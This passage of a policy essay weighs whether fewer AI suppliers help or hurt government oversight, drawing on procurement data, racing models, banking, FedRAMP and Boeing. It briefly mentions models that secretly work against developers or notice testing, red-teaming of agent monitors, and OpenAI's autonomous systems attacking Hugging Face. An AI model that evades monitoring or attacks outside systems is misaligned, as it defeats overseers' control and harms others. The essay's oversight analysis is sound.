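In practice, an extra bid saves less than in the example. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Public Procurement Directives* (2025) estimates that each extra bid lowers the contract price by an average of 2.5 percent. The average number of bids fell from 5.4 in 2006–2010 to 3.4 in 2017–2024, which at that rate would make the average contract about 5 percent more expensive. Contracts above €20 million, which account for 62 percent of spending under the directives, still attract more competition, with an average of 9.2 bids.

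In 2023 the European Court of Auditors called the previous ten years "a lost decade" for competition. In 2021, 42 percent of contracts went to a sole bidder, nearly double the share in 2011, and Slovenia had the highest rate, at 73 percent. The average number of bidders fell from 5.7 to 3.2 over the same period, according to EUobserver's *EU public procurement reform 'ineffective', find auditors*.

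The auditors blamed administrative burden, overly restrictive criteria, specifications tailored to one firm, and market concentration. The first two resemble the complaints about assurance rules, but the Commission's figures make it doubtful that paperwork was the main cause. The time companies spent on each tender fell from 16 person-days to 11. The number of published tenders rose by nearly 70 percent after the EU changed its rules. If 100 tenders with 5.4 bids each had become 170 tenders with 3.4 each, total bids would have risen slightly, from 540 to 578. The periods behind these figures do not match exactly, but the decline in bids per tender may largely reflect a similar number of bids spread over more tenders.

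Small firms did not obviously lose out either. The Commission found that small and medium-sized firms won 71 percent of contracts in 2017–2024, up from 64 percent before the reform. The auditors looked at a different period and found no increase in these firms' share.

### Why American officials often stop at one bid

In fiscal 2015, 44 percent of the US federal procurement budget went to contracts that drew a single bid (Kang and Miller 2021, *Winning by Default*). To find out why, Kang and Miller studied 6,981 contracts for information technology and telecommunications from fiscal 2004 to 2015, worth roughly $150,000 to $1 million each. Officials could choose whether to seek competing bids on these contracts and did so for 34 percent. The average contract drew about 1.6 bids.

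In Kang and Miller's model, an official spends time and money to find each extra bidder and then negotiates. The official can offer sellers a choice between a fixed price and terms that adjust as the work proceeds. Sellers with low costs choose the fixed price, so the official can reduce their profit without an auction.

Kang and Miller estimated that 94 percent of sellers had low costs and that a high-cost seller would charge about $41,000 more on a job that cost a low-cost seller $361,000. Because high-cost sellers were rare, avoiding them entirely would have saved only $4,500 per contract on average, and finding another bidder cost about $1,700. If officials had to search hard enough to expect at least two bids, the agency would pay suppliers $950 less per contract but spend $1,340 more on searching. Kang and Miller found little sign that corruption or administrative hurdles explained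 the lack of bids.

These results suggest that requiring more bids on ordinary IT contracts would save little money. They are less informative about a rule that shrinks the pool of sellers, because the model takes that pool as given and measures prices, not software quality. If only one supplier has the required certificate, officials cannot get a second eligible bid however long they search. Brand loyalty can have the same effect. Among the wider set of contracts that officials chose not to open to competition, the reason was a patent, a copyright or a particular brand in 64 percent of cases.

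### More bidders, worse work

Bulow and Klemperer assumed that an extra bidder is as good as the rest. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) tested what happens when that may not be true. Pentagon offices generally had to advertise contracts expected to exceed $25,000 on a government website, but could choose whether to advertise smaller ones. The study compared contracts on either side of that threshold, using about 86,000 awards of $10,000 to $40,000 from fiscal 2015 to 2019.

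The share of contracts that offices advertised rose from about 30 percent below the threshold to 50 percent above it. Advertising increased the number of bids by roughly 60 percent and cut the award price by 6 percent, but performance got worse. The share of contracts that ran over budget rose by about 1.4 percentage points at the threshold. The rule changed whether an office advertised in only about one case in five, so advertising itself raised the risk of an overrun by about five times as much, or 7 points. By the same calculation, advertising increased delays by a similar amount and lowered the chance that a small business won, normally about three-quarters, by about 14 points.

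Advertising contracts increased overruns mainly because different firms won them. Firms did not seem to work less carefully on advertised contracts. When Carril and colleagues compared each contractor only with itself, the effect on overruns shrank from 7.6 points to 2.2, too small to distinguish from zero. In contracts this small, officials almost always have to accept the lowest quote that meets the specification, so they cannot pay a little more for a firm they know to be reliable.

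Whether advertising benefited the government depended on how complex the purchase was. Carril and colleagues ranked product types by complexity, measured by how often small contracts for them ran over budget. For the simplest quarter, which included fuel and lumber, advertising lowered prices by 4 percent with no clear change in performance. For the most complex quarter, it lowered prices by 9.6 percent but increased overruns and delays. In the model they built from these data, the overruns on the most complex purchases outweighed the lower prices. Advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would save the Pentagon about $104 million a year more than the uniform $25,000 rule.

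The contracts lasted 54 days on average and excluded research, so they are very different from multiyear contracts for AI systems. Officials awarding larger contracts can consider quality and a firm's record, which should reduce the harm from weak bidders.

### What the defense mergers did to competition and prices

Researchers can use large mergers to study the loss of major suppliers rather than marginal ones. Between 1990 and 2000, the five largest defense contractors raised their share of Pentagon contract spending from 21.7 to 31.3 percent, mainly through mergers. Officials had encouraged firms to combine, notably at a 1993 dinner later known as the "last supper". *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes that the consolidation depended on this policy.

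Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, compared product categories that a merger affected heavily with those it barely touched, using 97 categories from 1985 to 2001. A merger of firms with market shares of a and b percent raises the HHI by 2ab if nothing else changes. When Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, they had 21.62 and 4.86 percent of guided missile contracts, so the merger should have added about 210 points there. In weapons, they had 0.02 and 20.68 percent, so it should have added less than one point.

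They estimate that a merger between two firms with 10 percent of the market each, which adds 200 points, increased the share of spending awarded without competition or on a single bid by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. It also moved about 5 percent of spending from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus ones, under which the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. As a check, they examined the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which regulators blocked, and found that competition did not decline in the categories it would have affected most.

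However, costs did not clearly rise. If anything, spending fell in the categories that became more concentrated. Across 194 major weapons programs, costs at merged contractors rose by an estimated 1 to 2 percent relative to other contractors, a difference that could be due to chance. Carril and Duggan attribute the lack of a clear increase to the government's bargaining power. The Pentagon is the main buyer of many of these products, sometimes the only one, and a contractor that overcharges today risks losing later work.

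That protection is weaker in AI. Leading developers make most of their money from commercial customers, so an agency's threat to stop buying matters less to them than it would to a missile maker. The average defense category in the study had an HHI of about 645, partly because the categories were broad, while a market split equally among three AI suppliers would have an HHI of 3,333. The study therefore provides little reassurance about prices in a market that begins with so few firms.

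Cost figures from before 2002 do not capture every loss either. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s and that three sources supplied 90 percent of missiles, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security* (2022). As demand rose during the war in Ukraine, a Pentagon official, Halimah Najieb-Locke, warned that relying on a smaller pool of contractors limited everyone's ability to increase production (Thropp, 2023). An agency can pay a fair price for years and find out that it has too few suppliers only when it needs more than they can deliver.

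### When a smaller pool helps the buyer

An agency can describe the lumber it wants and reject a bad delivery, but it cannot list in advance every wrong answer that an AI tool for drafting letters to veterans might give. The GSA clause therefore requires only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy. When a contract cannot fully specify quality, price competition tends to favor firms that spend little on quality, so screening bidders first can save the agency money.

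The European Commission's proposed Public Procurement Act, published in September 2026, makes a similar distinction. Quality would normally count for at least 30 percent of a bid's score, but buyers could decide on price alone where the specifications can ensure quality, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* reports that the proposal also aims to reverse the rise in single bids. The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council.

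The auction example shows when screening is worth the cost. Suppose five firms would bid, with costs between $1 million and $2 million, and a certificate requirement removes two of them. The expected price rises by about $167,000, from $1.33 million to $1.5 million. If both removed firms were weak and each bidder had an equal chance of winning, a weak firm would have won 40 percent of the time without the requirement. The requirement therefore pays for itself if a weak winner would have cost the agency more than $417,000 in repairs, delays and replacement ($167,000 ÷ 0.4). If only one of the two was weak, that threshold doubles to about $833,000. If both were good small firms, the agency pays $167,000 more for no benefit.

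Careless firms may win a larger share of contracts than their share of bidders, because cutting corners lets them bid low. That strengthens the case for screening, but only if the screening detects carelessness. A firm can meet all 110 of the Pentagon's security controls and still sell a chatbot that misstates benefit rules. The long decline in the number of small defense contractors also doesn't show whether the Pentagon lost its worse suppliers or its better ones.

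Current AI prices are also a poor guide to what agencies lose when fewer firms bid, because developers have offered them assistants almost free. If rivals leave while prices are low, agencies may not notice the effect until they renew at full price. Carril and colleagues discuss an auction design that sets a price floor as well as a ceiling, to limit how far cheap suppliers can undercut better ones. A floor could have ruled out the developers' one-dollar offers, though agencies would have paid more at the time.

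An agency can also test quality directly by paying several vendors to draft replies to the same 200 letters and having its own staff grade the replies without knowing which vendor wrote them. This excludes the vendors that write the worst replies, rather than those that cannot pay an assessor's fee.

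## The case that fewer AI suppliers are easier to oversee

Some people think having few suppliers of the most capable AI systems is worth it, even though agencies get fewer bids and may pay more when suppliers leave. They argue that qualified inspectors are scarce and can examine only a few companies closely. A company with few rivals also has less reason to rush its safety checks, and a large company has more to lose from an accident.

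### What close inspection takes

Outside evaluators used to focus on testing finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses a lot, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A model may also recognize that it is being tested.

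Checking these things requires working inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions.

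METR's work shows what such access can reveal. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up the company's research but had not doubled its pace. The confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a doubling and a higher figure described as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which had both versions, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which nobody could have checked from the public report alone.

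Overseeing AI suppliers takes a lot of skilled labor. METR spent eleven weeks on a related assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27.5 person-weeks for one question at one company. If every developer needed four such studies a year, six developers would require about 14 full-time evaluators, and thirty would require about 72. Few people can do this work. The Pentagon had 633 certified assessors for ordinary cybersecurity and still faced a shortage.

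Evaluators may be less scarce in a few years. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, enough for 142 person-years at $500,000 each, although the money must also cover other projects. Small teams can also find serious problems quickly. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and one person each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. New vulnerabilities turned up in both cases.

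A shortage of evaluators is also a reason to choose whom to inspect, which is possible even in a large market. Evaluators could study the three most capable developers closely even if thirty were selling models. If a hundred application vendors build on those three developers' models, the models still need only three deep inspections. The argument therefore supports having few developers of the most advanced models, but it gives no reason to drive out application vendors.

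### What evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' terms differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | Scale | What they examine | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto conclusions but can redact confidential information |
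| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including saved versions of the model, test records and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | The same, and OpenAI must formally confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
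| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | The same, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Problems can arise during this stage, long before a release, so METR wants to see the records.

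Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment. Its staff, whom OpenAI approves, can read the models' raw reasoning and request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee receives the full, unredacted findings, but the published terms do not provide for sharing them with any government agency.

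Apollo Research negotiated similar rights to explain the limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI removes evidence or declines to confirm an employee's account, Apollo can say so. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

### Companies set the terms

The main weakness of these arrangements is that they are voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

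OpenAI's program shows that a contract can give evaluators less access than a company promised. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program does not keep Altman's promise.

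Redaction weakens even the more generous arrangement at Anthropic. METR published its conclusions about the speed of research there, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing, but an agency reading the report still has to rely on METR's judgment of the removed evidence.

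Trusting an evaluator's word is riskier when the field has no agreed methods. Accountants check a company's books against fixed rules, so two of them should reach roughly the same answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" is premature. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, and inspecting a few firms in private would slow the development of the standards that inspectors need.

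Congress could address some of these problems by giving evaluators a legal right of access, or GSA could write one into its agreements with developers. Such a right would be easier to enforce against five companies than fifty, but having few suppliers does not by itself give officials the power to inspect them.

### A model of the race

The argument about rivalry goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modelled how careful competing teams would be if the first to build a powerful AI won everything. In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins.

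The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to its rivals, where e measures "enmity". If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is 1, the most capable team's advantage over the least capable is no bigger than what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. When μ is 5, the advantage is five times as large, so dropping precautions helps less.

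In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose one team gives up a small amount of safety, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e. The lost safety matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1 ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Adding rivals does not change how much a team gains from cutting a corner, but it makes the team less likely to be the one that causes the disaster. So each team takes less care.

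If every team knows every other's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the top two. The leader wins and chooses

s = Δ ÷ e

again up to a maximum of 1. It needs only enough speed to make the runner-up give up.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. For each of the three cases, the table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the formulas for teams with an enmity of 0.5.

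| What teams know | μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 5 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 14% | 22% | 38% |

More teams usually mean more danger, which supports the case for a small market. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1 percent. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. The benefit disappears by ten teams.

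More information can also raise the risk. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When skill matters a lot, learning about rivals' capabilities raises the risk in a two-team race from 3 to 10 percent, because a leader with a close competitor now knows that it must hurry, but when skill matters little, the same knowledge lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

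This gives some support to Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. It is also a reason to be cautious about assurance rules that make developers publish how capable their unreleased models are. Agencies could ask for safety evidence without requiring this.

### Two close rivals can race as hard as ten

When teams can see each other's progress, the number of teams matters only because it affects the gap between the top two. With μ at 1, the average gap is 0.33 for two teams and 0.09 for ten, but the gap in a particular market can be far from the average. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.05 ahead in a two-team market chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. A leader that is 0.5 ahead in a ten-team market takes full precautions.

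The leading AI developers seem closer to the first situation, judging by the Pentagon technology chief's remark that the leader changes every month. A government that cut the field from six close competitors to three would probably do little to slow the race. The cut might even speed up the race if the companies that left had been far behind and their staff and computing power went to the front-runners.

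A small group of companies can more easily agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and making agreements that move everyone away from the risky outcome. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra, and Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators. Six companies could sign the White House accord in one day. Each additional close competitor that stays outside such agreements makes them harder to keep, which is a reason to want few leading companies.

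The model is a thought experiment with no supporting data. It has a single race and no customers, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and sell them to buyers who can refuse an unsafe product. If a large buyer such as the Pentagon refused to pay for systems without adequate tests, companies would gain less by skipping the tests, however many were competing.

### What a large company has to lose

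Suppose a developer can gain $50 million by skipping a month of tests, and that this adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that destroys the company. If the company is worth $1 billion, its owners' expected loss is $10 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. If it is worth $20 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, and the tests are worth doing. The larger company can also spread the cost of a permanent safety team over more sales. The medical device evidence fits this pattern. Once patients could sue, injuries from large manufacturers' devices fell more than injuries from small manufacturers' devices.

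But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage to other people, skipping the tests costs society an expected $1 billion, five times the larger company's expected loss. Releasing early may also be worth more to a larger company. If it gains $500 million from the extra month, it will skip the tests too. And OpenAI had plenty to lose in 2026, yet its autonomous systems still attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

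### What bank crises show

Economists have examined a similar argument about banks. In *Comparing Financial Systems* (2000) and *Competition and Financial Stability* (2004), Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale set out reasons why a few large banks might be safer than many small ones. When banks compete for deposits, they have to pay savers more, so they have less profit to protect and more reason to take risks. Supervisors may also find a few banks easier to watch. But the 2004 paper showed that the result depends on the model, and that competition sometimes makes banks more stable.

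In *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (2006), Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine studied banking crises in 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. They measured concentration by the share of bank assets that the three largest banks held. Countries with more concentrated banking systems were less likely to have a systemic crisis, even after allowing for economic conditions and regulation. But countries whose rules and institutions restricted competition were more likely to have one.

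These findings seem to conflict only if concentration means a lack of competition. Concentration measures how sales are divided among companies, while competition is the pressure on a company from rivals and possible entrants. The United States had about 14,000 commercial banks in the mid-1980s, so concentration was low. But many states restricted branches, so a bank in a small town might face hardly any competition. More than 1,600 American banks failed or needed federal help between 1980 and 1994. A country with five large national banks is much more concentrated, but each may have to compete in every town.

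John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló objected to the theory in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They pointed out that banks with little competition charge higher interest rates, which lead borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a business can choose a safe project that returns 12 percent, or a risky one that has a 40 percent chance of returning 20 percent and otherwise bankrupts it. At an interest rate of 6 percent, the safe project leaves the business 6 percent after interest and the risky one an average of 5.6 percent, so it chooses the safe project. At 10 percent, the safe project leaves only 2 percent and the risky one an average of 4 percent, so it chooses the risky project and the bank's loan is more likely to default.

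Something similar could happen with AI. If an agency has $1 million for a chatbot and the model costs $600,000, $400,000 is left for staff to check the answers. If a dominant supplier charges $900,000, only $100,000 is left. The supplier may be as careful as before, but the agency supervises its product less.

The banking study also ended in 1997. In October 2008, Iceland's three largest banks, which dominated its banking system, all failed within a week. Concentrated systems may have fewer crises but still have very bad ones, and a study that only counts crises will not show their severity.

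Banks also differ from AI developers in regulation and competition. Large banks have resident examiners with legal powers, and regulators require them to hold enough capital to absorb losses. The countries in the study had bank supervisors of varying quality, so the results are weak evidence about a concentrated industry without them. The few leading AI developers compete intensely, so they lack the comfortable profits that are supposed to make banks protected from competition cautious.

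### Models that no supplier controls

Limiting the number of suppliers does little about open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw or monitor the copies that other people run. Users can also retrain those copies to remove safeguards.

Outsiders can still examine an open-weight model before its release. OpenAI asked METR to review how it had tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had fully followed five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly followed the other. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds at which it would have called the model high-risk, or the reasoning behind them. After the weights were released, an evaluator's advice could no longer affect every copy.

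Open-weight models are not far behind the best ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model trailed the leading models by three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If so, much of what inspectors find in a leading company's newest model will soon apply to open-weight models, which nobody can recall. In the racing model, the leading companies also have a close rival that no American purchasing rule can remove.

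An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers gains some control because it can test the model as much as it likes and no supplier can change it without notice. But the agency also takes on the developer's job of monitoring and fixing the model, and few agencies have the staff for that. If having fewer suppliers raised prices, more agencies and contractors might choose free open-weight models, and a policy meant to make AI easier to supervise would leave inspectors unable to supervise some of it.

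## The case that dependence on a few suppliers weakens oversight

Inspecting a few companies closely helps only if officials can act on what they find. Critics of markets with few suppliers argue that an overseer cannot credibly refuse a supplier it needs. Inspectors may find a serious problem, describe it accurately and approve the product anyway.

Suppose reviewers find a flaw in an agency's main computer system that could lead to a breach costing $500 million. Refusing the system makes sense if the chance of a breach times $500 million exceeds the cost of doing without it. If the agency can switch to a rival for $5 million, it should refuse once the chance of a breach passes 1 percent, but if switching would cost $200 million, the threshold rises to 40 percent.

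The supplier can make the same calculation. If the repair costs $20 million and a refusal would cost the supplier $100 million in profit, it will make the repair for the first agency. The second agency will tolerate a much larger risk, so the supplier can leave the flaw unrepaired and keep the $20 million.

### A cloud the reviewers could not reject

In April 2020 FedRAMP began reviewing GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for agencies and contractors with sensitive data. ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The reviewers wanted diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers, and asked Microsoft to start with email. They said Amazon and Google routinely provided this much detail. Microsoft sent a paper on its general approach to encryption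 that didn't show where the encryption happened. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

By then the Justice Department had been using GCC High for more than three years, and other agencies and defense contractors had adopted it too. FedRAMP's rules let agencies use a product during its review. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer took Microsoft's side. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024, but his team managed to examine only two of the product's many services. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" but noted that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP approved it on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown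 risks.

Eight months earlier, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, had reported on a different Microsoft failure. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and took about 60,000 State Department emails, according to CIO Dive. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, in a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). It wanted that culture overhauled, partly because of the company's "centrality in the technology ecosystem". But the Board could only make recommendations, and agencies that ran their email on Microsoft's software could not easily switch to another supplier.

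Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had since met the conditions, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. This may explain some of the delay, but not why FedRAMP approved a product whose security its reviewers still could not judge.

A better reply to the critics is that the government created this dependence itself, since Amazon and Google also sold approved clouds. If agencies had waited for FedRAMP's decision, a refusal would have caused them little disruption. More suppliers would not have helped agencies whose staff already kept years of email and documents in one company's software. Under FedRAMP's new Class A, a popular product could again spread too widely before its full assessment for FedRAMP to refuse it.

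### Letting the company check itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it has a program that lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to this program. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 people, or roughly one for every 33 Boeing employees in the program.

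The MAX's new MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, while federal guidance was based on a four-second response. Some Boeing employees checking the aircraft for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the authorized employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

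Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners since it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, so most American engineers who know how to check such an aircraft work there. AI developers have a similar advantage over government, because few outsiders know how the developers trained their models.

But the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees long before the industry shrank, and it does the same with makers of small aircraft and parts. Competition also contributed to the failure. Boeing hurried the MAX because Airbus was selling a more efficient rival, and two firms can compete as intensely as ten. The FAA also kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, which shows that it could still act against the country's only large manufacturer, although it did so only after China, the European Union and others had grounded the aircraft. That supports having several independent regulators, regardless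 of the number of suppliers.

FedRAMP's outside assessors have a milder form of the same conflict, because the supplier hires and pays them. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately warned FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos formally recommended Microsoft's GCC High, and it denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism that they were unwilling to put in their reports. An assessor with fifty small clients risks little of its income by offending one, but it could lose much of its income by offending a client the size of Microsoft. Transluce's unpaid work at OpenAI avoids this problem.

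### Fear of losing one more firm

In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five accounting firms that audited nearly all large American companies, over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. Clients left within weeks, and the firm stopped auditing public companies after a jury convicted it in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that the four remaining firms audited 78 percent of American public companies, which accounted for 99 percent of public companies' sales.

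In August 2005 KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in taxes. Instead of indicting the firm, the Justice Department filed a charge that it agreed to postpone and eventually drop. In return KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organization could hurt innocent workers and the national economy.

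If the four firms had been the same size, losing KPMG would have raised the HHI from 2,500 to 3,333. Some companies would have had fewer than three firms to choose from, because an auditor may not sell certain other services to a company it audits. In a GAO survey published in 2008, 82 percent of large companies said their choice of auditor was limited to three firms or fewer.

Sparing KPMG from indictment in 2005 did not prevent further misconduct. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty after senior staff used stolen information about which of its audits the industry's regulator planned to inspect. The later case is weak evidence of whether an indictment would have worked better, because it involved different people and a different part of the business.

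The 2005 settlement still punished KPMG, and prosecutors also charged individual partners. GAO concluded in 2008 that concentration in auditing did not call for immediate action. In 2002, the available punishment destroyed Arthur Andersen. Regulators with smaller penalties do not have to choose between ruining a company and letting it off. GSA's right to suspend an AI model is one such penalty, but an agency will hesitate to use it unless it has another model ready.

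### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers rules or their enforcement to its own advantage. Small groups may find this easier, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a favorable law is worth $600 million to an industry and a lobbying campaign for it costs $20 million. With six equal companies, each gains $100 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. With 100 equal companies, each gains $6 million, so none would pay for it alone.

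*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about how regulatory capture might happen in AI. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers consider, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic researchers, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas Stigler predicted that established firms would seek barriers against newcomers. The interviews record experts' concerns but do not measure how much influence the companies had.

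A draft law that Anthropic circulated confidentially in Congress is an example of industry influence. Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

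The draft would not require evaluators to have a license. This could relieve the shortage of evaluators and make it easier for small developers to find one, but it would leave no official check on an evaluator's competence or independence. Companies routinely propose legislation, and legislators need technical advice from people who build the systems. A law that closely followed the company's draft despite objections from others who had a fair chance to be heard would be stronger evidence of capture than the draft itself. Critics saw the text before Congress acted, but only because someone leaked it.

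Companies can also gain influence by hiring officials. Microsoft hired the Justice Department information officer who had defended GCC High, and later Lisa Monaco, who had launched the department's campaign against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Microsoft told ProPublica that the first hire had "absolutely no connection" to the approval and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts. Even if both statements are true, officials who may want a job in the industry have more reason to avoid offending a company when there are few other large employers.

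Having many companies does not prevent regulatory capture. The trucking companies Stigler studied were numerous, and they still benefited from rules that kept newcomers out. Even when there are only a few rivals, they may disagree about regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

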